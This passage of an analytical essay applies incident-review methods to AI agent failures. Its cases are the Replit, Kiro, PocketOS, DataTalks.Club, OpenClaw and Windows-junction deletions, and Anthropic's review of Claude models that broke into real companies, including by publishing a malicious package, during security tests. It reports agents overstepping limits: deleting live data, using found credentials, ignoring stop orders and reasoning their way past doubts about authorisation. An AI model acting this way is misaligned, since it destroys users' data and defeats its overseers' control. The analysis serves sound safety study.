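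| Dekker's restorative questions | He needed his records back and a true account of what happened. | It owed him both, and owed its other users a fix. | It can't make amends, so the people responsible for it have to. |
| Blameless postmortem | What did the platform show him about where his data was? | How did an agent doing development work get access to live records? | What was in its prompt when it issued the commands? |

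The Stack was harder on Lemkin and suggested that he should have read the manual. It has a point about the recovery, because he had spent a day calling the agent deceptive and then seems to have believed what it told him about the backups. The criticism is less fair about the shared database. Replit advertised its product to people with no coding skills, so the substitution test should compare Lemkin with a beginner.

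The result for Replit depends on what it is compared with. SaaStr, which had reason to be angry with Replit, describes unenforceable code freezes as a problem with all vibe-coding platforms. Replit's choice may therefore be excusable by its rivals' standards, but that doesn't make it safe.

Reviewers can run the substitution test on the agent. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the scenario, current models wiped the live records in about half the sessions, so the original agent was probably not unusually careless. When most people would have made the same error, reviewers usually turn to the conditions, partly because nobody can redesign people. But developers can retrain models, so a failure that many models share may be a reason to change the models as well as the database settings.

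### What changes when the operator is a model

The standard argument against punishing operators is that it leads people to hide their errors. An agent has no job to lose, and the software can log its commands whether or not the agent reports them. A model could learn to stop admitting mistakes, though, if its developer penalised it for admitting them during training. The argument still holds for the people around the agent. An engineer who widened its permissions, or a manager who put off separating two databases, may know things that aren't in any log and could withhold them to avoid punishment.

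Local rationality applies well to AI agents because reviewers need a record of the information the agent had and the goal it was pursuing, and a saved prompt contains much of both.

Replays add a new complication, because they may not reproduce the failure. In *The Postmortem With No Root Cause*, Pan describes an agent that wrongly told a customer that the company had approved a refund. When the engineers replay the session, the agent gets the answer right nine times in ten. If they keep asking why it failed, they conclude that "the model sampled a bad token", meaning that it happened to pick an unlucky continuation, which gives them nothing to fix. Pan prefers Allspaw's question of how the wrong answer became plausible. Here, the customer's record was ambiguous, the prompt never stated that the agent lacked authority to approve refunds, and the eligibility check came back before the authorisation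 check. Engineers can change each of those conditions and measure whether the failure rate drops.

Pan concludes that such an incident has no root cause in the usual sense. It still has contributing factors, and a condition that raises the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in ten is well worth removing.

Running the substitution test by replay takes many runs. An agent that fails one time in ten will get through five replays without failing 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), so a reviewer who saw five clean runs might wrongly decide that the conditions were fine. It takes 29 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Resampling, which restarts a recorded session from a chosen point, helps show where the trouble began, but it needs repeated runs for the same reason.

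Even a blameless review can miss how the agent understood the task if the review form has no field for it. In *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference*, Pan recalls an outage in which an agent read the instructions for restarting a stuck queue, decided that the symptoms matched a different problem, and ran the recovery script for that problem. The engineer completing the postmortem entered in the "Root Cause" field that the instructions were incorrect, but they were fine, and rewording them fixed nothing.

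Pan would add four fields to the form:

- What the agent inferred, in words copied from its trace
- What it should have inferred
- Which signal it missed
- What change to its information or tools would have led it to the right inference

Public evidence on the Replit deletion fills in only the second field, that the database held live records. The agent's remark about empty queries hints at the first, but it comes from the confession, not a trace. Pan's proposal is based on experience with engineering teams, not a trial, and it fits misread situations best. If an agent had every relevant signal and broke the freeze anyway, the third field would be blank. The next reader could still learn from the blank field that nobody had found a missing signal.

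### Kiro and "user error"

In mid-December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to explore their costs. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

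Amazon published a reply, labelled a correction, that attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's permissions were broader than expected.

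The two sides disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. Their accounts of the December outage are mostly consistent. The newspaper's sources said Kiro chose to delete the environment, and Amazon didn't deny this in its reply. Amazon explained why nothing stopped the deletion, but Kiro's choice still needs explaining.

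That choice could have come from several misreadings. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal repair when the environment is a disposable test copy. If Kiro mistook the live system for a test copy, it misread the situation. If it knew that customers were using the system, it may have misread the goal and treated a clean rebuild as more important than keeping the service running. The first error calls for clearer labels on live systems, and the second for an explicit instruction about downtime. Tighter permissions would limit the damage from either error but wouldn't show which one had occurred. Amazon's internal postmortem may have dealt with this, but the company's public explanation covers only the access settings.

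Amazon argued that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error, but replied that in this case a person hadn't. Amazon's standard resembles Reason's substitution test but is much easier to satisfy, because Reason's test concerns what a comparable operator would probably have done. To pass that test, Amazon would need to show that a qualified engineer with those permissions would also have deleted the environment. If most engineers would have tried something gentler first, the agent's judgment contributed to the incident along with the permissions.

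A second Amazon statement shows even more plainly how blaming a person can end the inquiry into an incident's cause. Amazon's retail website had a run of outages in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Financial Times reporting that an internal document initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before the review meeting. Amazon stated that only one of the outages involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI", but in the same statement it said that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

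By Amazon's own account, a tool drew a wrong conclusion from an old page and an engineer acted on it. Calling this user error singles out the last person in the sequence. A reviewer applying local rationality would ask why the advice looked sound to the engineer, whether the tool showed the date of its source, and why nobody had updated or removed the page. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance, so its engineers may have asked some of this in private. Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that a company with a healthy engineering culture would accept that its tool had contributed and explain what it was changing. Amazon explained what it was changing but resisted accepting that its tool had contributed. It also sells Kiro to other companies, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer bad settings as the explanation.

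Replit handled the publicity far better, but its explanation was nearly as limited. Masad accepted responsibility and separated the development and production databases. That was the right first repair, though an agent with no access to live records can still overwrite a week of work in development. He didn't explain why the agent ran the commands after receiving a freeze instruction. SaaStr noticed this gap and doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

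### Who pays, and how much

Lawyers and insurers can object that a review that assigns no fault doesn't establish who should bear the cost of a loss, or how much of it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses this problem for groups of AI agents and robots. In its system, each agent or human supervisor signs the messages it sends, so that nobody can secretly alter the record. The system then reruns events to test whether removing a message would have made the harm less likely. It reports its findings under the four headings of negligence law (duty, breach, causation and harm). An auditor can therefore find that someone broke a rule but that the breach made no difference to the harm.

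The results are degrees of responsibility between 0 and 1. If either of two commands would have caused the harm without the other, each gets one half. The degrees needn't add up to one and aren't shares of the damages, which a court would still have to set. Du and Chen present their findings as an input to legal judgment, not a replacement for it.

The objection has some merit, but it supports holding two separate inquiries rather than turning the incident review into a trial. Aviation already partly separates them. US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil suits for damages, though litigants can use factual material that the agency's investigators collect. A company can do something similar by using the same logs for both inquiries and promising engineers that it won't base their discipline on what they tell the incident review, unless they were reckless.

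Liability also depends on how the agent understood its task. If Replit's software dropped the freeze instruction before the deletion, the case against Replit gets stronger. If the instruction was in the prompt and the model overrode it, Anthropic, whose Claude models powered the agent, faces harder questions. If Lemkin's wording left database commands out of the freeze, some of the responsibility shifts to him. A court would need the prompt, just as an incident reviewer would. It would also need evidence about the setup, because Du and Chen acknowledge that their method can't detect influence that passes through a shared environment instead of through recorded messages. At Replit, development work and the live site shared a database, and a complete record of the messages might not have shown that.

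## Four deletions of 2026 with the same last step and different misreadings

In 2026, after the Replit case, agents deleted a software company's database, a teaching community's course platform, hundreds of a Meta researcher's emails and about 48,000 of a lone developer's files in four separate incidents. Each ended with an agent deleting data that somebody wanted, but the agents seem to have got different things wrong before that step. Guarding the delete command, the obvious remedy, would not correct those earlier mistakes.

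The evidence is uneven. The software company's founder and the head of the teaching community published long accounts. The researcher posted a few messages and screenshots, and the developer's story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

### PocketOS: what the agent was asked and what it did

PocketOS makes the software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database with a single request to Railway, which hosted it. The request also deleted the backups stored alongside the database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record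 of who they were.

Crane describes the task only as routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system where PocketOS tests changes. He doesn't quote his request. The agent found mismatched login credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and he didn't know that it could also delete live data. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account and explains why nobody could undo the deletion. Railway waited 48 hours before removing the data when a customer deleted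 a volume from its dashboard, but removed the data immediately when a program deleted one through its API, the interface that other software uses.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered the missing data, Tom's Hardware reported. Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

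### What the agent assumed

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It also said it hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume or read Railway's documentation. If this is true, the agent misread the situation by mistaking live storage for test storage. But the agent wrote this confession after the event, and it has the same weaknesses as the Replit agent's. Nothing Crane or Railway has published confirms that the agent made this guess.

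A misread situation also can't fully explain the deletion. If the volume had served only staging, the loss would have been small, but the agent would still have used a credential meant for web addresses to delete something nobody had asked it to delete. So it either misread its authority as well or knowingly exceeded it. There is better evidence for this than for the misread situation, since Crane and Railway both report that the deletion was the agent's own idea. The reasoning trace from just before the request might show whether the agent assumed that a working token gave it permission.

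The rule that the agent confessed to breaking is less clear than Crane suggests. As the agent quoted it, the rule forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that keeps track of versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. The agent argued afterwards that the deletion was far worse than anything mentioned in the rule, and most people would take the rule to cover it too. But a model could have read the rule narrowly beforehand and seen no conflict. If so, rewriting the rule to cover deletions on any service would be an easy improvement, though nobody should rely on it to prevent them.

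It also isn't clear how a staging task led the agent to a live volume. Staging and the live system may have shared one volume, in which case PocketOS would need to separate them. Or the agent may have picked up the wrong volume's ID, in which case it would help to show the environment's name next to the ID wherever the agent might read it.

### CAST applied to the PocketOS agent

In a CAST analysis, the loss is the rental firms' records, and the hazard is an agent that can delete live data. The safety constraint is that nothing should delete live data until someone who knows it is live has agreed.

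Crane stands at the top of the control structure at PocketOS. He gave Cursor its task and its project rules, and he stored the token where the agent could read it. Cursor's software added its own rules, sent the prompt to the model and ran whatever commands came back. The model chose the commands, including one to Railway's API, which acted on the volume. The volume held both the database and its backups, so losing the volume meant losing both. Railway and Anthropic also shaped these controls from outside, Railway by deciding what tokens could do and how deletions worked, and Anthropic by training the model.

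Feedback should have come back up the same structure. The model got the output of its commands, Crane got the model's messages and Railway's documentation, and Railway got its customers' complaints. The table gives each controller's process model and the feedback that might have corrected it.

| Controller | Process model | Why it seemed right | Feedback that could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
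| Crane | The token was for managing web addresses, and the backups would survive an accident. | He had created the token for that job and got no warning about its other powers. Railway presented volume backups as protection. | A list of the token's powers when he created it, and a trial restore of the backups |
| Cursor's software | Unknown. It ran the request. | Cursor's documentation describes guardrails for live systems, but Crane and Railway don't explain why these let the request through. | A prompt asking Crane to approve any deletion on an outside service |
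| The model | By its own later account, the deletion would affect only staging. | It was working on a staging task. | A query showing what used the volume, Railway's documentation, or a question to Crane |
| Railway's API | The token was valid and the request named a volume. | Customers' deployment scripts relied on the API to act on any valid request. | A label on the volume marking it as live, with a confirmation step that only a person could complete |
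| Railway's management | Customers could undo a deletion. | The dashboard allowed 48 hours for it. | Reports from customers who had lost data through the API |

Cursor's row has the least information, and reviewers would need Cursor's help to fill it in. One possible explanation is that a guardrail that reads the text of a command couldn't have detected that this volume was live, because the request contained `volumeDelete` and an ID but nothing about what the volume was for.

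The entry for Railway's management is an inference from two exchanges. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *Postgress volume lost*, a customer reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and asked for the live data back. A Railway employee replied that a deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. But when Crane told Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, about the PocketOS deletion, Cooper answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway's support staff therefore seem to have understood the API better than Cooper did. Similarly, news of the pilots' confusion at Lexington did not reach the airport.

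The forum customer also appears to have made the mistake without an agent. People can pick the wrong volume even though they know that "production" and "staging" mean different things, which is how Abdelwahab contrasts them with agents.

### Competing diagnoses of the PocketOS deletion

Crane blames the incident on Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and puts off the question of the model's responsibility. He points out that he was using the most expensive model available to him, with explicit safety rules, to answer the objection that he should have bought a better one.

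Railway disputes Crane's complaint that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it has full control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens but didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Both may be right, because the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes for ordinary scripts limit which projects or environments a program can reach, but Crane also wanted to limit what it could do there. A token for managing the live site's web addresses has to reach the live environment, so one of Railway's narrower tokens might have allowed the same deletion.

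Abdelwahab comes closest to blaming how the agent understood the task. He writes that an agent works from "an interpretation of a task, and that interpretation can drift". That fits what happened, but he is describing agents in general and offers no evidence from the session. Railway also benefits from stressing the agent's strangeness. To its credit, it still changed its own product, and deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too. Railway also publishes "skills", written guides to what an environment is and what an agent should check before it acts. These address the misreading directly, though there is no evidence yet that one would have prevented this deletion.

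The incident databases record much less about causes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* carries a machine-assigned label, "lack of capability or robustness", and lists the AI as the main cause, but has no field for what the agent believed. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the agent as acting "after misinterpreting a routine task". That places the error in the wrong part of the agent's construal. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent misunderstood the staging task. It was wrong about the volume and about what it could do when it met an obstacle, and a clearer description of the task would have corrected neither error.

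Crane himself groups incidents by outcome when he lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agent did damage. In one, from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading. If so, Cursor could fix it with ordinary debugging, but that would not stop a model from guessing wrongly about a volume.

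### DataTalks.Club: a list that changed

DataTalks.Club runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the night of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, destroyed the servers, network and database behind the club's course platform, along with two and a half years of students' work. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a detailed postmortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. Nobody has checked his account independently, but he takes the blame in it, which makes it more credible.

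The tool involved was Terraform, which builds and removes cloud equipment according to a written description. It records everything it has built in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` removes everything listed there.

Grigorev was adding a second website to the club's existing infrastructure. Claude had advised him to keep the two apart, but sharing would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He was working on a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one, so Terraform started from an empty list and began to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates. He told Claude to work out which resources were new and delete only those.

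While Claude was deleting them, Grigorev copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with it, so the state file now described the live platform. Claude then proposed using `terraform destroy`, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing items individually. That made sense to Grigorev, who hadn't noticed the swap, and he let it go ahead.

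The agent misread the scope of the request, which covered only the duplicates, and treated everything in the state file as a duplicate. The same command would have been reasonable before the old file arrived. The missing feedback was a fresh list of what the command was about to remove. Terraform can show such a list and wait for approval, but Grigorev's timeline records an "auto-approve" command, which skips the wait.

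In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls telling Claude not to touch production and to show him the list of resources first. The postmortem doesn't mention the request for a list. If he did ask, and Claude showed him one for the early deletions but not for the last, the agent may also have misread a standing limit, though only the session log could settle that. He also says in the interview that he was running Claude in a mode that skips permission prompts and that he approved the final command, whereas in the postmortem he just didn't stop it.

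Fortune (2026) instead traced the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop that confused the automation about what was "real". That mistake explains the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` didn't endanger the live platform until the correct state file arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* calls the case one of "improper supervision". Grigorev was careless about the permission prompts, but he did read the agent's last proposal, and he agreed to it because he shared its mistaken belief about the list. Supervisors in that position need a way to see what's on the list, which an instruction to pay closer attention doesn't give them.

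Amazon's cloud service, which hosted the platform, had kept a hidden copy of the database and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev then added deletion protection and independent backups, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He also moved the state file to shared storage, which does more than his other repairs to prevent the original confusion, because the file can no longer go missing when he switches laptops.

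### The inbox: a limit that may have dropped out

Summer Yue is Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026 she let OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, go through her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about it. She had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway. One of its commands included the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a list to keep. She ordered it to stop three times from her phone between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued until she ran to the computer.

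Yue says the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the session and lost the instruction. If she is right, the agent misread a standing limit, as in the version of the `orders_test` case where the backup instruction disappeared. The missing feedback was a reminder of the limit after compaction.

That label is provisional, because Yue wasn't sure herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to someone who suspected that other instructions had encouraged the agent to act on its own. She wrote that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand, but "Maybe I missed something". A leftover instruction could have led the agent to think it had general permission to act, which would be a misread authority. CoClaw, an unofficial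 archive about OpenClaw, also notes that the public evidence doesn't independently confirm that compaction caused the loss. If the text that the software kept after compacting the session still contained the instruction, Yue's explanation would be wrong.

The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) classifies the event as an agent "ignoring a critical safety rule". If Yue's account is right, the rule was no longer in the agent's prompt, and this classification is an example of the confusion HSE warns about.

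Compaction doesn't easily explain why the agent continued after Yue sent three fresh orders to stop. The software may have held her messages until the agent finished its current task, in which case the model never received them. Or the model may have received them and continued anyway, which would be more worrying than a lost instruction. Either way, Yue needed a stop command that halts the program directly, without relying on the model to act on it.

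### The 48,000 files: copies that led to the originals

The September case is the least certain of the four. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported on 25 September 2026 that Claude Code had "allegedly" deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. The developer had described the deletion in a Reddit post that is no longer available. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the most technical detail but cautions that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. The account below is the developer's.

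The developer was repairing software for analysing historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told Claude to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the working originals alone. Claude finished ten repair jobs without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy used for testing.

An existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The agent's script followed the links and deleted the files it found there. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files in total. Of these, 7,332 were from the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 belonged to the live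 project. The script also wrecked the project's stored version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

On this account, the agent misread the situation by mistaking links to the originals for part of a copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes it this way too. Deleting the folders would have been fine if they had been part of the copy, as the agent apparently believed. But a count of deleted files doesn't show what the agent believed. A programmer who understands junctions can still accidentally write a cleanup script that follows them, and that would be a slip. Reviewers could search the session for any mention of the junctions before the agent ran the script. Without such a mention, "situation" is only the more likely label.

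The missing feedback would have been easy to provide with a trial run that printed each file's true location without deleting anything. It would have listed thousands of files outside the mirror. The ten earlier repair jobs succeeded without any such warning, but they may never have required the agent to clear out a folder full of links. Yue's test inbox gave no warning either, because it was too small to trigger compaction.

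After the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. It apparently reported the damage at once, whereas Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake "tends to keep going".

### Would tighter permissions have been enough?

Wang and colleagues observe that a deletion can result from carelessness in the model, excessive authority or a misread task. Each cause needs a different repair, as the four cases show. Repeating Yue's instruction after compaction wouldn't have helped the PocketOS agent identify the live volume, and a check for directory junctions wouldn't have shown Grigorev what was on his list.

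Many engineers would answer that these misreadings don't matter much, because they can't cause a deletion if the agent has no power to delete live data. Grigorev now takes this view. He doesn't think blocking particular commands is enough, and describes an agent that was blocked from using the usual delete command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. He thinks an agent shouldn't be able to reach the live database at all. Crane similarly wants the limits built into tokens and interfaces, because a model can fail to follow a written rule. Wang and colleagues also advise keeping credentials for live systems where an agent can't get them.

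For these four incidents the objection is largely correct. In each there was a restriction that could have prevented the loss. But the misreading would have survived the restriction:

| Case | Restriction that could have prevented the loss | What the same misreading could still do |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token that could only manage web addresses | Change a password or setting in staging that the live system also uses |
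| DataTalks.Club | A separate cloud account for the new website | Destroy parts of the new website that Grigorev wanted to keep |
| The inbox | Permission to read emails but not delete them | Delete too much later, once Yue had approved some deletions and granted the power to carry them out |
| The 48,000 files | Permission to delete only inside the mirror | Copy or test the wrong version of a file |

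The inbox is the easiest case for the objection. Yue had asked only for suggestions, and an agent can make suggestions with read-only access.

Restricting the agent to the mirror would have been harder. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can touch, but Antipov notes that the built-in version doesn't work on Windows without a Linux layer. The restriction would also have to check each file's real location. If it checked only the apparent folder, it would have treated files reached through the 614 links as part of the mirror, as the agent seems to have done.

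People also set permissions based on their understanding of the system, which can be wrong. Crane thought his token was for web addresses. Grigorev thought his state file was already in shared storage and that his backups would survive the database's deletion. A company that relies only on permissions needs someone to have understood the system correctly beforehand, and that is often the same person who misjudged it.

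The other reply to the objection is that a misreading can do harm again on a machine with different permissions, and there is some evidence of this. cc-safe-setup, a web page for a tool that adds safety checks to Claude Code, lists an earlier user report in which Claude followed a junction on Windows and deleted the user's entire directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. That agent ran a later model than the one at PocketOS, so the problem hasn't gone away with newer models.

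This evidence is thin. The web page promotes its own remedy, and its junction case is a user's report. The Opus 5 agent's explanation was "Sorry, typo", which would make its error a slip rather than a misreading. Still, if both junction stories are true, two users lost files in the same way, and a tighter sandbox on one user's machine would not have protected the other's files.

Companies should probably restrict permissions first, since that is quick and doesn't depend on knowing what the agent thought. Railway's 48-hour delay now protects all its customers, including people who choose the wrong volume themselves. But Railway can't protect files on a developer's laptop or emails in someone's inbox. Anthropic could train its models to check for junctions before deleting a folder, which would help users on any machine. That depends on somebody tracing the error to a junction and reporting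 it.

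## Anthropic's two diagnoses of the same security-test incidents

Outsiders mostly have to guess what the agents behind those deletions believed, because they haven't seen the full sessions. Anthropic had much better evidence when its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests in 2026. It had complete transcripts, including the reasoning traces, and could rerun the models from any point. Even so, it changed its diagnosis within six weeks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, mainly blamed the test set-up, which had led the models to believe that their targets were simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

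The incidents happened while Anthropic was testing how well its models could hack, so the models ran without the safeguards that block such attacks in its released products. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack anything.

### What happened in the tests

Each test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it with access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

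Anthropic found three incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth in August, in a set of transcripts the July search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then found a real company with almost the same name. It broke in, downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. Three other runs attacked the same company. | The company's system stopped responding. |
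| An internal research model | Its assigned target shut down automatically partway through the test. It looked for the target elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system. | It recognised a real company and stopped. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. | The session timed out while it was preparing another package. |
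| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, tried to abort the task and couldn't. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. | It used up the amount of text it was allowed to process. |

Anthropic has studied the first three incidents in depth and made only a preliminary assessment of the Opus 4.6 one.

### The July diagnosis and its withdrawal

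In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. In an alignment failure, the model itself doesn't behave as its developers intend.

On this view, the models misread the situation. They had reason to think that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, because the prompt had ruled out the internet and security tests often contain realistic details. Their job was to attack a simulated company, so by the working test for misreadings, the fault was their mistaken belief about what they were attacking.

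Some of the behaviour that Anthropic described in July fitted this diagnosis badly. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 had written that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then found reasons to dismiss the concern. One was that the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign of staging, although the date was correct. Anthropic conceded that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went "fall short of ideal behavior", but was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

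A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their surroundings were real.

In September, Anthropic said it shouldn't have claimed so strongly that the models believed their targets were simulated, based only on what the models said. Their reasoning traces had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic attributed the mistake partly to its hurry to disclose the incidents.

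The two faults in the September diagnosis occur at different stages of an error. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing, so it affects how the model comes to understand the task. Recklessness means continuing the task even when that could cause harm. A model can be reckless without being biased if it correctly recognizes that its target may be real and attacks anyway.

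Anthropic had an interest in the July diagnosis, because a bad setting is less embarrassing than a bad model. Amazon had a similar interest when it blamed Kiro's outage on access controls. The September diagnosis is more believable because it reflects worse on Anthropic's product, but its reassuring claims about newer models still need outside checks.

### Four ways to find out what a model believed

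Anthropic's main method is still reading the trace, which shows what the model wrote before each action without being asked to explain itself. But models don't write down everything that influences them. Even when a model repeatedly writes that the internet is simulated, the trace doesn't show whether those statements led to its actions.

Investigators can also ask the model follow-up questions by cutting the transcript off at some point and inserting a human message, such as a question about whether the target is real. This is better than the questioning that followed the Replit deletion because investigators can ask before the harm as well as after it, and can repeat the question many times. But in both cases, the question changes the prompt. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often got a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?".

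Resampling is a more direct way to test what caused an action. The investigators edit the transcript, for example by adding evidence that the target is real, and then rerun the model from that point many times to see how often it takes the harmful action. If the model attacked because it believed the target was simulated, evidence that changes this belief should also change how often it attacks.

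The results depend on how realistic the edits are. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the response to each command to avoid repeating the attacks on real systems. Each rerun also began with the earlier part of the transcript, so a model might behave badly partly because it was continuing the behavior already there. Claude models also classified most of the results, and staff couldn't check every classification. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

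Interpretability tools examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. Another, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a particular word. The descriptions can be made up, and a score for a single word is hard to interpret, so Anthropic looks for cases where both tools support the same interpretation.

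Despite its retraction, Anthropic says it trusts traces and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That justifies some caution about the newer methods. But resampling deserves more weight when reviewers want to know whether a belief caused an action, because it is the only one of the four methods in which researchers change the evidence and observe what the model does next.

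### Opus 4.7 and the assumption of permission

Opus 4.7's trace explicitly described the website and its users as real. When asked follow-up questions, the model identified the company as real 89% of the time and said it had authorisation 75% of the time. It had inferred that it was authorised because the company shared a name with the fictional target and the model could reach it from the exercise network.

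Resampling supports that account. The model took some action against the company's site in about 69% of reruns of the unedited transcript. When Anthropic made the business look more real by adding a domain registration record showing it was years old, the rate barely changed, to about 67%. When Anthropic instead added a banner to the site's output saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and nearly all of those actions were reading pages or data. The rate fell to 0% with an explicit note from the operator forbidding access.

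The model attacked the company despite knowing it was real, but changed its behavior when a banner forbade access. Its main fault was therefore a wrong assumption about its authority. The fault could also be described as misreading the exercise's scope, because the model thought the company was one of the targets, and the banner is relevant to both authority and scope. In either case, a clearer warning that the company was real would not have prevented the attack.

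The assumption was also careless. When asked to divide its confidence among three explanations of what the system was, the model on average gave 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. Attacking with what the model itself estimated as a one-in-four chance of hitting an unconnected company is reckless, even if the assumption is sincere. Without prompting, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

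When the investigators asked who had given permission, and whether that covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had none. This shows that the model could work out the right answer when asked. Its answers are weaker evidence that it had known all along, because the wording of the questions strongly suggested the answer.

### The research model and the evidence it misread

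The internal research model tried to find out where it was. After its target disappeared, it tested the internet connection and wrote about the results at great length. A well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast, which suggested a simulation. Other evidence, such as genuine security certificates, pointed to the real internet. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet.

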